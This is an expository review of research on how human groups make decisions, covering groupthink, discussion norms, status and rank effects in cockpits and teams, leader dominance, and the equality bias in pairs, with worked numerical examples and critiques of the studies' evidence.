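These experiments tested the instructions as a package, so they cannot show which of the rules helped. The ban on voting may have accounted for much of the effect. In a group of four that votes, three people can rank the magnetic compass highly without hearing from the one member who knows that a compass is almost useless on the Moon. If they need that member's agreement, they have to ask why that member disagrees. Some of the effect could also come from the extra attention, since the uninstructed groups received nothing to read in place of the rules.

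All three studies used the same puzzle, which has an official answer and rewards logic, unlike a decision about how to spend a budget. Waugh also warns that office politics, status differences and lack of time could stop a group from following the rules. Requiring everyone's agreement is also risky because it gives each member a veto. Someone who cares more about winning than about the answer can hold out until the others get tired.

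### Groupthink

In the 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis proposed that some of the worst decisions by American governments came from a norm of agreement. He used the term groupthink for what happens when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically.

Aldag and Fuller (1993) set out the theory of groupthink step by step in *Beyond Fiasco*. The group must be cohesive, but cohesion alone is not enough. Groupthink becomes more likely when the group has little contact with outsiders, its members come from similar backgrounds, its leader is not impartial, and it has no norm of working methodically. Stress adds to the risk, especially when the group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters and take silence for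 assent. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers few options, ignores the risks of the one it prefers and makes no plans in case it fails.

Most of the early evidence came from case studies. Janis examined five foreign-policy decisions, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. Someone who knows that an invasion failed can easily find faults in the discussions that led to it, and similar faults might appear in the records of decisions that turned out well. A study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster had this weakness. Its investigators coded statements from the official inquiry and found twice as many that fitted groupthink as contradicted it, but they had no successful launch for comparison. The statements also gave no information about whether the decision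 makers were a cohesive group, which the theory requires.

Laboratory experiments gave mixed results. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, student teams discussed a crisis at a school under leaders trained either to invite ideas or to press for their own solution. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but it made no difference whether the members already knew one another. In 1978, Courtright told some teams that arguing is the best way to solve a problem and others that they had to cooperate and had little time. Among teams that had to cooperate, the cohesive ones voiced less disagreement than the others, as Janis would have predicted. But this was the only significant result, and the task, finding ways to recruit students to the University of Iowa, had no correct answer by which to judge the decisions.

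Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink*, varied cohesion and the quality of a group's decision procedures. Highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the poorest decisions, and moderately cohesive groups made the best ones. This pattern emerged only after they redefined their cohesion categories, so it is weaker evidence than a result they had set out to test.

Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues came closer to producing groupthink deliberately. They gave groups a label to strengthen cohesion and threatened members' self-esteem, and groups subjected to both made poor decisions. In a later experiment, groups under the same conditions did better when they had an excuse ready in case they failed. This suggests that members were partly trying to protect a favourable image of their group, and that having an excuse made this less urgent. If so, the harmful norm in these groups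 was a form of loyalty more than a wish to agree.

Aldag and Fuller concluded that experiments had not consistently supported the theory of groupthink, even though it was almost universally accepted in popular opinion. The weakest part is the claim that group cohesion is the essential cause. Flowers's result suggests that a leader who presses for a favourite option can narrow discussion among strangers too. This fits the evidence on hidden profiles, where early talk of preferences harms groups that have only just met. The theory could be right that discouraging dissent is harmful even if it is wrong about cohesion.

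What groups value in discussion may also change as consensus forms. Mellody (2025), in *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus*, studied a Reddit forum where people judge whether someone behaved badly in a dispute. Users valued agreement more while opinion was divided, and dissent more once a moderate consensus had formed. When consensus was strong, they showed no preference. The forum's questions have no provable answers, so the study cannot show whether valuing dissent at that point led to better verdicts. But it is evidence against the idea that pressure to agree always builds as a group nears a decision.

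### Arguing to win, to learn or to get along

A norm is a rule about how members should behave, while a motive is what a member wants from the discussion, such as being right, getting their proposal adopted or staying on good terms with the others. The review *Motivated information processing in group decision making* challenges the usual assumption that members of experimental groups simply cooperate, and reconsiders hidden-profile research with competitive motives in mind. If members compete, a fact may stay hidden because the person who knows it wants to keep it hidden, and not only because nobody remembered it.

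Competition can also change how people present the information they do share. Klocke cites an experiment in which group members made facts about their favoured option sound more positive than they were, and facts about the other options less positive. A manager can, without lying, describe the same delivery record as "two late shipments in five years" or as "a history of late shipments".

Yet competition did not stop people from learning to solve the Wason task in Maciejovsky and Budescu's auctions. One likely reason is that everyone in that task can see the four cards, so competitors cannot hide evidence, even if they argue badly. Competitive motives should do more damage when each member holds facts that nobody else has, because one person can then withhold evidence the group needs.

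The wish to get along can also keep members from sharing facts, such as one that would embarrass a colleague. Among the teams that Courtright told to cooperate, the cohesive ones voiced less disagreement. When team members know different things, disagreement often brings out unfamiliar facts.

### Do all the members have to follow the norm?

The example of the three managers and their ten facts shows why the number of members who follow a norm matters. All three know the four facts for supplier B, and each also knows two of the six facts for A. Suppose managers who follow the norm report everything they know, managers arguing for B mention only the facts that support it, and everyone believes what they hear.

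| Managers who report everything | Facts for A known to manager 1 | Manager 2 | Manager 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Manager 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Managers 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A manager needs to know at least five facts in favour of A to see that it is better than B. If only manager 1 follows the norm of honest reporting, manager 1 still knows just two facts in favour of A, while the other two managers learn enough to judge A and B equal. If managers 1 and 2 both follow it, only manager 3, who is arguing for B, knows that A is better. Honest reporting helps the listeners more than the speaker, so people may stop doing it if they notice that others don't do the same.

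If managers 1 and 2 suspected that manager 3 was arguing to win, they could protect themselves by asking whether the third sheet had any facts for A, since they know they each had two. That question is much harder to evade than a general invitation to share information. In a real meeting, though, people seldom know how many relevant facts a colleague holds.

Opposing advocates can expose some of the facts each would rather hide, as lawyers do in court, but only if someone on the other side knows those facts. If manager 1 argued just as hard for A, the group would hear A1 and A2, but A5 and A6 would stay hidden because only manager 3 knows them.

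Other norms also work badly when only some people follow them. Suppose two people estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower at 200 and 500 metres. If each moves halfway towards the other, they meet at 350. If only the first person moves, going halfway each time, they eventually reach 500. If only the second moves, they end at 200. In both cases the group ends up with the answer of whoever was less willing to listen, and that answer is further from the true height than 350. This does no harm if stubborn people are usually right, and in some experiments on exchanging estimates the more accurate people did tend to be more stubborn. But someone who is arguing to win has a reason to be stubborn whether or not they are right.

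Some norms help a person even if no one else follows them. A manager who judges arguments fairly will make better use of whatever the others choose to reveal, and anyone can ask a dissenting colleague to explain. So a group does not need every member to follow every norm, but members depend on one another most when the relevant facts are scattered among them.

None of the experiments on norms directly tested what happens when one person argues to win and the rest argue to learn. Postmes and colleagues, Waugh and Courtright induced a norm in whole groups or gave every member the same instructions, so their results also cannot show how many members must follow a norm before it has an effect. The examples of the managers and the tower lead to predictions about these questions, but they assume that people believe whatever they hear.

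### When members disagree about what counts as evidence

People can follow all four norms and still disagree because they judge evidence by different standards. Suppose a hospital committee is comparing two wound dressings. Two controlled trials favour the old one, and four experienced nurses report that wounds heal faster under the new one. A doctor who counts only trials prefers the old dressing, by two to none, while a ward manager who counts each trial and each nurse's report equally prefers the new one, by four to two. Neither is hiding anything, and each would change their mind for a better reason, but they disagree about which reasons are better.

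The Swiss students who rejected the right answer over the meaning of "married" had a similar problem, but they were a single group that happened to disagree. The experiments on norms did not vary whether members shared a standard of evidence, so they do not directly measure how much such a disagreement harms a group's decisions.

Members can sometimes settle a dispute about standards by checking a fact it depends on. The doctor might explain that nurses tend to try a new dressing on less serious wounds, which would heal faster anyway. The ward manager can check the records, and if the doctor is right, both have the same reason to discount the reports. The dispute is harder to settle if the ward manager trusts the nurses because they notice patients' pain, which the trials did not measure. Part of the disagreement is then about whether healing or comfort matters more, and more evidence about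 healing will not resolve that part.

Sharing a standard makes agreement easier even when the standard is poor. If everyone on the hospital committee counted only the nurses' reports, they would choose the new dressing quickly and unanimously, without asking what the trials had found.

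## How do gaps in status and power keep a good proposal from being adopted?

A group can agree on what counts as evidence and still treat the same fact differently depending on who reports it. Torrance's bomber crews failed to adopt a correct answer about three times as often when the gunner had it as when the pilot did. A gap in rank can block a good proposal in three ways. The person with the proposal may keep quiet, the others may give it too little weight, or a senior member may talk so much and listen so little that the group never considers it properly.

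The example of the three managers and two suppliers shows how each of these can affect a decision. Suppose manager 1 is now a director who will make the final choice, and managers 2 and 3 work for her. As before, all three know the four facts for supplier B, and each knows two facts for supplier A that the others don't.

If managers 2 and 3 each hold back one of their facts for A, the director ends up with four facts for A and four for B. The director believes everything the others say but still cannot tell that A is better.

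Now suppose the junior managers report everything, but listeners give a fact from a junior manager only a fraction of the weight they give one from the director. Everyone gives full weight to facts they already knew.

| Weight given to a junior manager's fact | Director's count for A | Each junior manager's count for A | Everyone's count for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
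| 0.25 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |

Both junior managers realise that A is better, because two of the four new facts each of them hears come from the director. All four of the director's new facts come from the junior managers, so discounting facts by the speaker's rank misleads the director most, and the director makes the decision.

The director could also spend most of the meeting explaining why B looks good. The other managers would then have less time to share their facts, and they might conclude that the director does not want to hear them.

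### How rank turns into presumed competence

The sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed expectation states theory to explain why people of different rank or social category have unequal influence in a group, even when the difference has nothing to do with the task. The theory applies to people who want to get a shared task right but do not yet know who is good at it, so they look for clues. Some clues bear directly on the task, such as a colleague's record on similar problems. Others are categories that people in their society associate with general ability, such as military rank or education.

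Members then form expectations about how much each person, including themselves, is likely to contribute. According to the theory, a category such as rank shapes these expectations unless something shows the group that it is irrelevant. By default, then, a crew will act as if a pilot should be better than a gunner at a logic puzzle, even if nobody has argued for this.

The expectations affect who gets a chance to speak, who takes it, how favourably the others judge what they hear, and who gives way in a disagreement. They also tend to be self-confirming. If a gunner says little because nobody expects much from gunners, the crew gets little evidence that this gunner is good at puzzles.

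Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues applied the theory to airline cockpits in 1998. According to Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, they argued that the same process operates between captains and first officers as between officers and enlisted personnel, or between men and women. They rejected the usual view that overbearing captains and timid first officers cause the problem. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) cites studies that found status effects for military rank, sex, race and education.

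The theory therefore explains sincere deference to status, not the prudent silence of a first officer who fears a bad report from the captain.

### Keeping quiet

Much of the evidence on silence comes from aviation, where a first officer has to watch for the captain's mistakes. Foushee observed in *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* that flight safety research had traditionally concentrated on the individual pilot's perception and reasoning. Flight records pointed to a different problem. Driskell and Salas describe cases in which junior crew members did not give the captain valuable information they had, often with severe consequences.

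In a 1971 simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach to landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control. But the study, as Driskell and Salas describe it, had no comparison with pilots of equal rank, some of whom might also have reacted too late. The flight records have the same weakness as the case studies of groupthink. Investigators examine cockpit conversations after accidents, so they learn much less about how often first officers keep quiet on flights that land safely.

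People can also point out a problem so gently that nobody notices. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), who studied how airline pilots correct one another, point out that drawing attention to an obvious error may challenge the other person's status, judgement or skill. Politeness theory, which describes how speakers avoid embarrassing their listeners, predicts that people will then speak more indirectly. The more embarrassing the mistake, the vaguer the correction is likely to be. A first officer who sees that the plane is too low might ask whether the captain is happy with the altitude, and the captain may not recognise the question as a warning.

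Keeping quiet can be a reasonable response to how senior people behave. Driskell and Salas describe a 1970 study by Katz in which lower-status members received assertiveness training before joining a group. They took part somewhat more, but the higher-status members responded with considerable hostility because they thought this behavior was inappropriate. In one cockpit incident, a first officer repeatedly gave the captain flight advisories until the captain replied, "Just look out the damn window."

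For this reason Driskell and Salas doubt that silence is a personal failing. In their view, the same person may be assertive elsewhere but deferential as a first officer, because everyone in the cockpit treats deference as part of the position. They cite work by Elizabeth Cohen, who increased the participation of low-status schoolchildren by changing what both high-status and low-status children expected of one another. If timidity had been the whole problem, the high-status children's expectations would not have needed to change.

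### Discounting what junior members say

Discounting is hard to measure in an ordinary conversation, because a junior member may also explain an idea less clearly or with less confidence. To remove these differences, Driskell and Salas ran an experiment without conversation. They told each of 78 male students at a US Navy technical school that he would work with a partner, who appeared on closed-circuit television but was actually a recording. Some students met "Lieutenant Webster", who outranked them, and others met "Seaman Webster", whom they outranked.

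Each student then looked at 25 slides, each showing two checkerboard patterns, and had to choose the pattern with more white. He made a first choice, saw his partner's choice, and made a final choice. On most slides the experimenters made the partner disagree. Earlier tests had shown that people chose each pattern about half the time, so there was no objective basis for preferring either man's answer.

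Students whose partner was a lower-ranking seaman kept their own answer in 73% of disagreements, compared with 57% for students whose partner was a higher-ranking lieutenant. They also rated the seaman as less capable than the other students rated the lieutenant (3.8 against 5.0), although neither man had shown any ability at the task. Expectation states theory predicts this pattern. The partner gave no reasons, so the students could not have been responding to better arguments.

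Driskell and Salas also tested the effect of stress. They told half the students that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task, and that only their own final score would count as the team's. They never released any gas. Under stress, both leaders and juniors became more willing to accept their partner's answer. The theory that stress concentrates authority at the top had predicted this for juniors, but it had also predicted that leaders would become less willing to listen.

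| | Kept own answer, no stress | Kept own answer, stress |
|---|---|---|
| Student outranked partner | 73% | 60% |
| Partner outranked student | 57% | 41% |

A formula from expectation states theory separates the two effects. The probability that a person keeps their own answer in a disagreement is

P = m + q(e₁ − e₂)

Here e₁ is how competent the person expects to be, e₂ is how competent they expect their partner to be, and q measures how much the difference between them matters in the situation. The term m is the probability that they would keep their answer when an equal disagrees. If the lieutenant was as far above the students as the seaman was below them, the status term adds some amount d for the higher-ranking students and subtracts the same amount for the others. Without stress, m + d = 0.73 and m − d = 0.57, so m is 0.65 and d is 0.08. Under stress, m falls to 0.50 and d is 0.09.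 This shows that stress made people much less sure of their own answers and barely changed the effect of rank. It does not test the formula, since two unknowns can always be fitted to two numbers.

This could still be dangerous in an emergency, because a captain's greater willingness to listen does not help if the first officer has become less willing to speak. The Navy experiment could not detect silence because the students always saw their partner's answer. Driskell and Salas also caution that their students could not end the threat by doing well, whereas a flight crew can. The experiment also cannot show that deference led to worse answers, because the slides had no correct answers.

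A related experiment used a task closer to pilots' actual work. As Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* reports, Fabre and colleagues (2022) asked 17 student pilots to decide in 50 scenarios whether to land or abandon the approach. The students decided first alone and then with an Airbus A380 captain, who followed a script and chose to land in all but the most extreme cases. The students took on some of the captain's willingness to take risks. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few participants and all of them decided alone first. A student might also sensibly assume that an experienced captain can judge a landing, which is a far safer assumption than that a lieutenant is skilled with checkerboards.

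A group may accept an idea only after a different person supports it. In an encyclopedia article on roles in groups, the psychologist A. Paul Hare describes a 1947 study of a home for girls, where the others accepted the ideas of some girls who were not especially popular after a popular girl endorsed them. The ideas had not changed, so the girls had been judging them partly by their source. A junior member of a committee may therefore do better by persuading one senior colleague beforehand than by addressing the whole meeting, though this gives the senior colleague a veto.

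### When the leader does most of the talking

In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Tost, Gino and Larrick proposed that leaders who feel powerful talk more, which leads other members to conclude that the leader does not value their views, share less information and perform worse as a team. The researchers tested this in three experiments, making leaders feel powerful by asking them to write a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone.

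In the first experiment, 20 teams of business and undergraduate students simulated an expedition up Mount Everest. Each team had a leader, a physician, a photographer, an environmentalist and a marathon runner, and each member had different information about matters such as weather, health and supplies. Over about 80 minutes, the team decided when to climb to the next camp and how to divide the oxygen. Half the leaders had done the writing exercise the day before.

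In the second experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder. All three members had the same 45 clues, but only one member had each of the other eight, and a team was unlikely to identify the culprit without those eight. One member of each team wrote about either having power or shopping at a supermarket. In half the teams, this person also wore a name tag that read "LEADER".

In the third experiment, 38 teams of four each chose a chief financial officer. Every fact that all members knew about the best candidate was negative, so members had to share the facts that only one of them knew to see that this candidate was the best.

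| Experiment | Leader's share of talking: powerful | Leader's share of talking: comparison | Team result: powerful | Team result: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everest expedition | 33% | 19% | 59% of goals met | 76% of goals met |
| Murder mystery, leader with name tag | 42% | 33% | 3 of 12 teams correct | 9 of 12 teams correct |
| Choosing an officer, no reminder | 35% | 24% | 0 of 9 teams correct | 5 of 9 teams correct |

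The comparison leaders did close to an equal share of the talking, which would be 20% in teams of five, 33% in teams of three and 25% in teams of four. So having a leader did not by itself produce a dominant speaker. In the murder mystery, members of teams with a powerful leader also reported learning fewer of the eight unique clues (4.2 versus 5.4).

The name tag mattered as much as the feeling of power. Teammates also found members without the tag more domineering if they had written about power. But these members talked little more than those who had written about shopping (36% against 34%), and their teams solved the murder about as often. Tost and colleagues conclude that a dominant speaker needs the others to let them talk, and that people do this for someone with a title. The comparison teams with a tagged leader did well, so the title alone did not hurt performance.

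Reminding leaders that the others could contribute removed the effect. In half the teams in the third experiment, the leader's instructions added that each member had a unique perspective and that hearing everyone's views could be critical to a good decision. Powerful leaders who read this talked about as much as the other leaders (28% against 26%), and at least half the teams under both kinds of leader chose correctly. The reminder was true and useful for this task, since members did have different facts. It might do less for a leader who already knows that and still prefers to talk. The evidence that the reminder changed the effect of power on decisions was also only marginal (p = 0.08).

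There are other reasons for caution. Teammates estimated how long the leader had talked, and nobody recorded the conversations. In the Everest experiment, the powerful leaders also wrote about how their past experience of power could inform their strategy for the next day, while the comparison leaders wrote nothing. Some of the powerful leaders may have taken this task as advice to be forceful. The difference in goals met was about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for the effect of writing a few sentences a day earlier.

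There were so few teams that different outcomes in two of them could have changed the result. If one more team with a powerful leader had solved the murder and one fewer comparison team had done so, the counts would have been 4 of 12 against 8 of 12, and the difference would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.10).

A more serious concern is where the data came from. In 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard University placed one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, on leave and asked journals to retract four of her other papers over concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. The journals have since retracted all four, according to Data Colada, the blog whose writers reported the evidence of tampering.

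Six of Gino's other co-authors then set up a website, Many Co-Authors, to record where the data in Gino's papers came from. As Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, they asked co-authors whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data for each study. Both of the other researchers on the leader power paper replied, and the website lists Gino as involved in all three of its studies. The website publishes these answers without checking them, and they are not evidence that anyone altered the data. The website also lists Gino as involved in all four studies in a related paper by the same three researchers, on why powerful people take less advice, so that paper cannot serve as independent support.

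Without these experiments, there is less evidence that dominant leaders harm decisions, but some remains. Flowers's school-crisis experiment, which does not rely on these data, found that leaders who pressed for their own solution narrowed the discussion. It varied what leaders did, which is a more direct test than varying how powerful they felt, but it does not show how often real leaders behave that way.

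A senior member can also use a larger share of the conversation to bring out what others know. In a 1996 study by James Larson and colleagues, three-person medical teams diagnosed patients. Each member had watched a different version of an interview with an actor playing the patient, so some facts were known to only one person. Like the groups in other hidden-profile experiments, the teams discussed more shared facts than unshared ones and raised them earlier. But the team leaders repeated more information about the case than the other members did, and they repeated unshared facts at an increasing rate as the discussion went on. A fact that a student has mentioned once is easy to forget, and the team is more likely to consider it if a senior doctor repeats it.

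### Real ranks and invented ones

In the experiments by Tost and colleagues, the leaders got their position from a name tag or a role in a game. They could not promote or dismiss anyone, and most teams would never meet again. People may defer much more to a manager who will decide their pay. But colleagues who work together for longer also learn who is good at what, which could weaken the effect of rank. Experiments with strangers cannot show which effect is stronger.

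Two of the older studies used real military ranks, which had consequences outside the experiment. One of them, *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decisions in B-26 Crews* (Torrance, 1954), studied bomber crews. The failure rates that Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report imply that if crews had adopted gunners' right answers as often as pilots', they would have adopted about 23 more of every 100.

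That figure probably overstates the effect of rank, because nobody assigned the airmen to their positions at random. Pilots and gunners may have differed in education and in practice at explaining things, so a gunner who had the right answer may have defended it less well. Driskell and Salas avoided this problem by randomly deciding which partner a student would meet, but their experiment left out the conversation, which made it less realistic.

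The evidence that rank affects influence is much stronger than the evidence that it makes decisions worse. Driskell and Salas found that influence differed greatly by rank, and other research on the same kind of task agrees. But influence affects the quality of a decision only if the junior member had the better answer. Torrance measured whether this was so, as did Tost and colleagues in their murder mystery and hiring task. However, Torrance's crew members were not randomly assigned to their positions, and there are doubts about the data from Tost and colleagues' experiments. A review chapter in the National Academies' *Team Leadership and Crew Coordination* suggests that groups do better when their more competent members have more status and worse when their less competent members do, so a gap in status can also help.

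Field studies extend the evidence to working teams. Tost and colleagues cite a qualitative study by Amy Edmondson in which teams with larger power differences learned less, and case studies by Eisenhardt and Bourgeois in which power inequality among top managers was associated with more political conflict and poorer performance. The researchers in these studies could not assign the hierarchies, however. A chief executive whose company is in trouble may make more decisions alone, so poor performance could be a cause as well as a result of unequal power.

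## When does unequal influence help a group?

Some people judge better than others, so a group that gives every member the same influence may do worse than if it had followed one person. This is the most serious objection to the idea that groups decide better when gaps in status and power are small. On this view, Torrance's bomber crews went wrong because pilots had more influence than gunners even when the gunner was right, not because pilots had more influence in general.

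### Two people and a faint target

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, worked out how far apart two people's abilities can be before a pair does worse than its better member. Pairs watched two brief displays of striped patches and had to decide which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each partner chose alone first, and if they disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how steeply their answers shifted towards the correct display as the contrast difference grew.

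They compared four models of what partners might tell each other. Each model predicts the pair's sensitivity from the partners' own sensitivities, s₁ and s₂. The last two columns show the predictions for a person with sensitivity 1 and a weaker partner.

| What the partners can use | Pair's sensitivity | Partner at 0.8 | Partner at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their choices, with a coin flip if they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
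| Their choices, plus feedback on who is usually right | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How confident each of them is | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| What each saw, and how reliable each one's eyesight is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

The confidence formula comes from a simple model of perception. A person's impression of the target is its true strength, d, plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. Sensitivity, s, is 1/σ, so less noise means higher sensitivity. Confidence is the impression divided by σ, so it has an average of d × s and a standard deviation of 1. If the partners add their confidences, the total has an average of d(s₁ + s₂) and, when their errors are independent, a standard deviation of √2. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives d(s₁ + s₂)/√2, so the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

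A partner therefore adds noise as well as information. If the weaker partner's sensitivity is a fraction r of the stronger one's, the pair beats its better member only if (1 + r)/√2 > 1, so r must exceed √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Suppose the stronger partner gets 84% of the answers right alone. A partner with r = 0.8 would get 79% right alone and raise the pair to 90%, while one with r = 0.3 would get 62% right alone and lower the pair to 82%.

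The weaker partner can do this damage while being honest. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether the bowler's foot crossed the line. An umpire may feel sure because the foot seemed to land well over the line, or because their eyesight is sharp. If the umpires share only how sure they are, neither can tell these two reasons apart. Both feel sure by chance about equally often, but the sharper umpire's confidence more often comes from where the foot landed. In the 0.3 example, the pair should give the weaker partner's confidence only 0.3 times the weight of the stronger partner's. It would then reach 1.04, slightly better than the stronger partner alone.

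The experimental results fit the confidence formula better than the other three. Fifteen pairs with similar eyesight outperformed their better members. The researchers then tested 11 more pairs and secretly added visual noise to one or both displays on some trials. The pairs still gained when both partners had the same conditions, but not when only one had the noise. When the weaker partner's sensitivity was less than 40% of the stronger partner's, the pair usually did worse than its better member.

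Pairs needed to communicate, but they did not need to know the results. Fourteen pairs who learned the right answer after every trial, but could share only their choices, did no better than their better members. Eleven pairs who could talk but never learned the answers still benefited from working together. Koriat's *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012) replicated the benefit without any interaction by taking the more confident answer from two people who had worked separately. But *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* credits Koriat with also showing that pairs do worse than one person when confidence is misleading. The benefit therefore depends on confidence going with accuracy, as in the estimation teams.

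The 0.41 threshold may not hold for other tasks or larger groups. In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024), groups of two to four people silently chose which of four patches was the odd one out by moving their fingers across a shared touchscreen. The groups beat their average member, but only 11 of 44 beat their best one. The size of the differences in accuracy within a group did not predict whether it beat its best member.

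### The equality bias

A pair could keep its weaker member from worsening its decisions by giving that member less say, but people do this too little. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures*, gave a similar visual task to pairs of men in Denmark, Iran and China. When partners disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, made the final decision for both. People gave their own and their partner's opinions nearly equal weight, however much the two differed in ability.

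Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reports on 98 participants working in pairs, with each pair completing 256 trials. When partners disagreed, the more competent one was right about 70% of the time but gave way in more than 40% of cases, while the less competent one was right about 30% of the time but gave way in just half.

Suppose that giving way had nothing to do with who was right on a given trial. The pair would be right (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 54% of the time when the better partner decided, and 50% when the weaker partner decided. Always following the better partner would have given 70%. Medical Xpress suggests that the better partner should have given way 30% of the time, to match how often the other was right. But that would give only 58% unless the better partner could tell when the other was right. Real pairs probably did better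 than these figures, because people can give way mainly when their partner sounds sure.

The bias persisted even when the researchers showed partners how well each was doing, paid them for correct decisions, or secretly made the weaker partner's test harder. Bahador Bahrami, one of the researchers, suggested that people may not want to take sole responsibility for a mistake or to exclude a partner. The review *Making better decisions in groups* adds that equal treatment may avoid conflict, and that members of small groups tend to match one another's expressed confidence, which further hides differences in ability.

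People who take advice for their own decisions tend to give it too little weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 data sets and found that people moved their estimates 39% of the way towards an adviser's on average, when moving halfway would usually be better. Signs of the adviser's quality affected how far they moved more than anything else. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 46 people also gave better advisers more weight, but typically less than half even when the adviser was more accurate than they were. Weaker members therefore seem to trust themselves too much both when they take advice and when they share a decision. Stronger members trust themselves too little when they share a decision, perhaps because they also share the blame.

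The equality bias may depend on each person having committed to an answer. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* (Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues, 2016), some pairs skipped the private choice and negotiated a joint answer immediately. The more reliable partner then dominated the decision, and pairs that had gained nothing from working together began to do better, even when the researchers had secretly added noise to one partner's display. Collecting private answers first protects independence, which is valuable when people are about equally good, but it may also give a poor judge a position to defend.

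### Matching influence to skill

The same reasoning applies when people estimate a quantity. Suppose three people make independent estimates that are right on average, but two have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 and the third has a typical error of 5. The average of all three has a typical error of √(1 + 1 + 25)/3 = 1.73, which is worse than either good estimator alone. Averaging only the two good estimates reduces it to 0.71.

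Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, simulated how such differences play out in a conversation. One of three people speaks at a time, and each listener moves part of the way towards the speaker's current estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (speaker's estimate − old estimate)

The weight w is 0 if the listener ignores the speaker and 1 if the listener fully adopts the speaker's estimate. For example, if w is 0.3 and the speaker's estimate is 0.3, a listener whose estimate is −0.8 revises it to −0.47. Moussaïd and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the lowest final error, using the same typical errors of 1 and 5.

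| Group | Best weights |
|---|---|
| Three equally good or equally poor members | Everyone gives everyone else about 0.2 |
| Two good members, one poor | The good members give each other about 0.2 and ignore the poor one, who gives each of them about 0.7 |
| One good member, two poor | The good member ignores the others, who give the good member 0.9 and each other 0.5 |

Equal influence is best only when members are equally skilled. Even when skill is unequal, a single leader is not always best, because a group may have two skilled members who should keep listening to each other.

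The researchers then let the simulated groups learn the weights over 100 discussions. After each one, a member gave a colleague more weight if the colleague's estimate had been closer to the truth than their own, and less weight otherwise. Groups approached the best weights only if members discounted their colleagues' estimates somewhat. This is because people who speak late have already improved their estimates by listening to others, so listeners overrate their skill. A manager who always speaks last may therefore seem wiser than they are.

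The simulated people give weight only to speakers, whereas real people can also weigh arguments. The simulation also assumes that the group learns the right answer after every discussion. This is realistic for a weather office, which can check its forecasts daily, but not for a board that approves one merger in ten years.

### Does status follow skill?

When groups cannot observe skill directly, they rely on status. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well this works for scientists. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated how well they expected themselves and each colleague to do on factual questions in their field. They answered five to ten such questions alone, discussed the results in most cases,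 and then answered again in private.

Experts agreed closely about each other's level of expertise, even in workshops where most of them had just met. The correlation between their self-ratings and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85. Ratings also generally rose with years of experience. But the ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop, before or after the discussion.

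Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so these results could easily have missed a modest relationship between status and accuracy. Averaged over the six workshops, the correlation between the two was about 0.2 in both rounds, and in the first round it was positive in four of the six. At that level, status explains about 4% of the variation in accuracy, so a group that defers to its best-regarded member is relying on a weak indicator of accuracy.

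In five of the six workshops, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the best-regarded person's answers, or more accurate. This comparison favours the group, because that person had answered before the discussion, while the group's average had benefited from it. Still, a group has to choose between deferring to that person and talking, and talking was usually the better choice.

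High-status people can also learn from the others. In the workshop on frog biology, people with higher status were slightly less accurate than their colleagues at first and more accurate afterwards, largely because several of the most experienced participants improved greatly. They would not have improved this way if they had announced their answers instead of discussing them.

Burgman and colleagues point out that experience improves judgement in some fields, such as weather forecasting, where feedback is quick and clear. Status is likely to be a better guide to good judgement in those fields, where colleagues can see who has been right, than in fields where mistakes take years to show. Yet people often most want an expert to decide when mistakes are slow to appear.

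### Stable and contested hierarchies

A second argument for hierarchy is that when a group has a clear ranking, people know who should do what and who gives way, so they waste less effort competing for position. This argument does not depend on leaders being better judges. *Collective Attention and Collective Intelligence* (Woolley, Chow and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that professional sports teams with clearer hierarchies cooperated more and won more.

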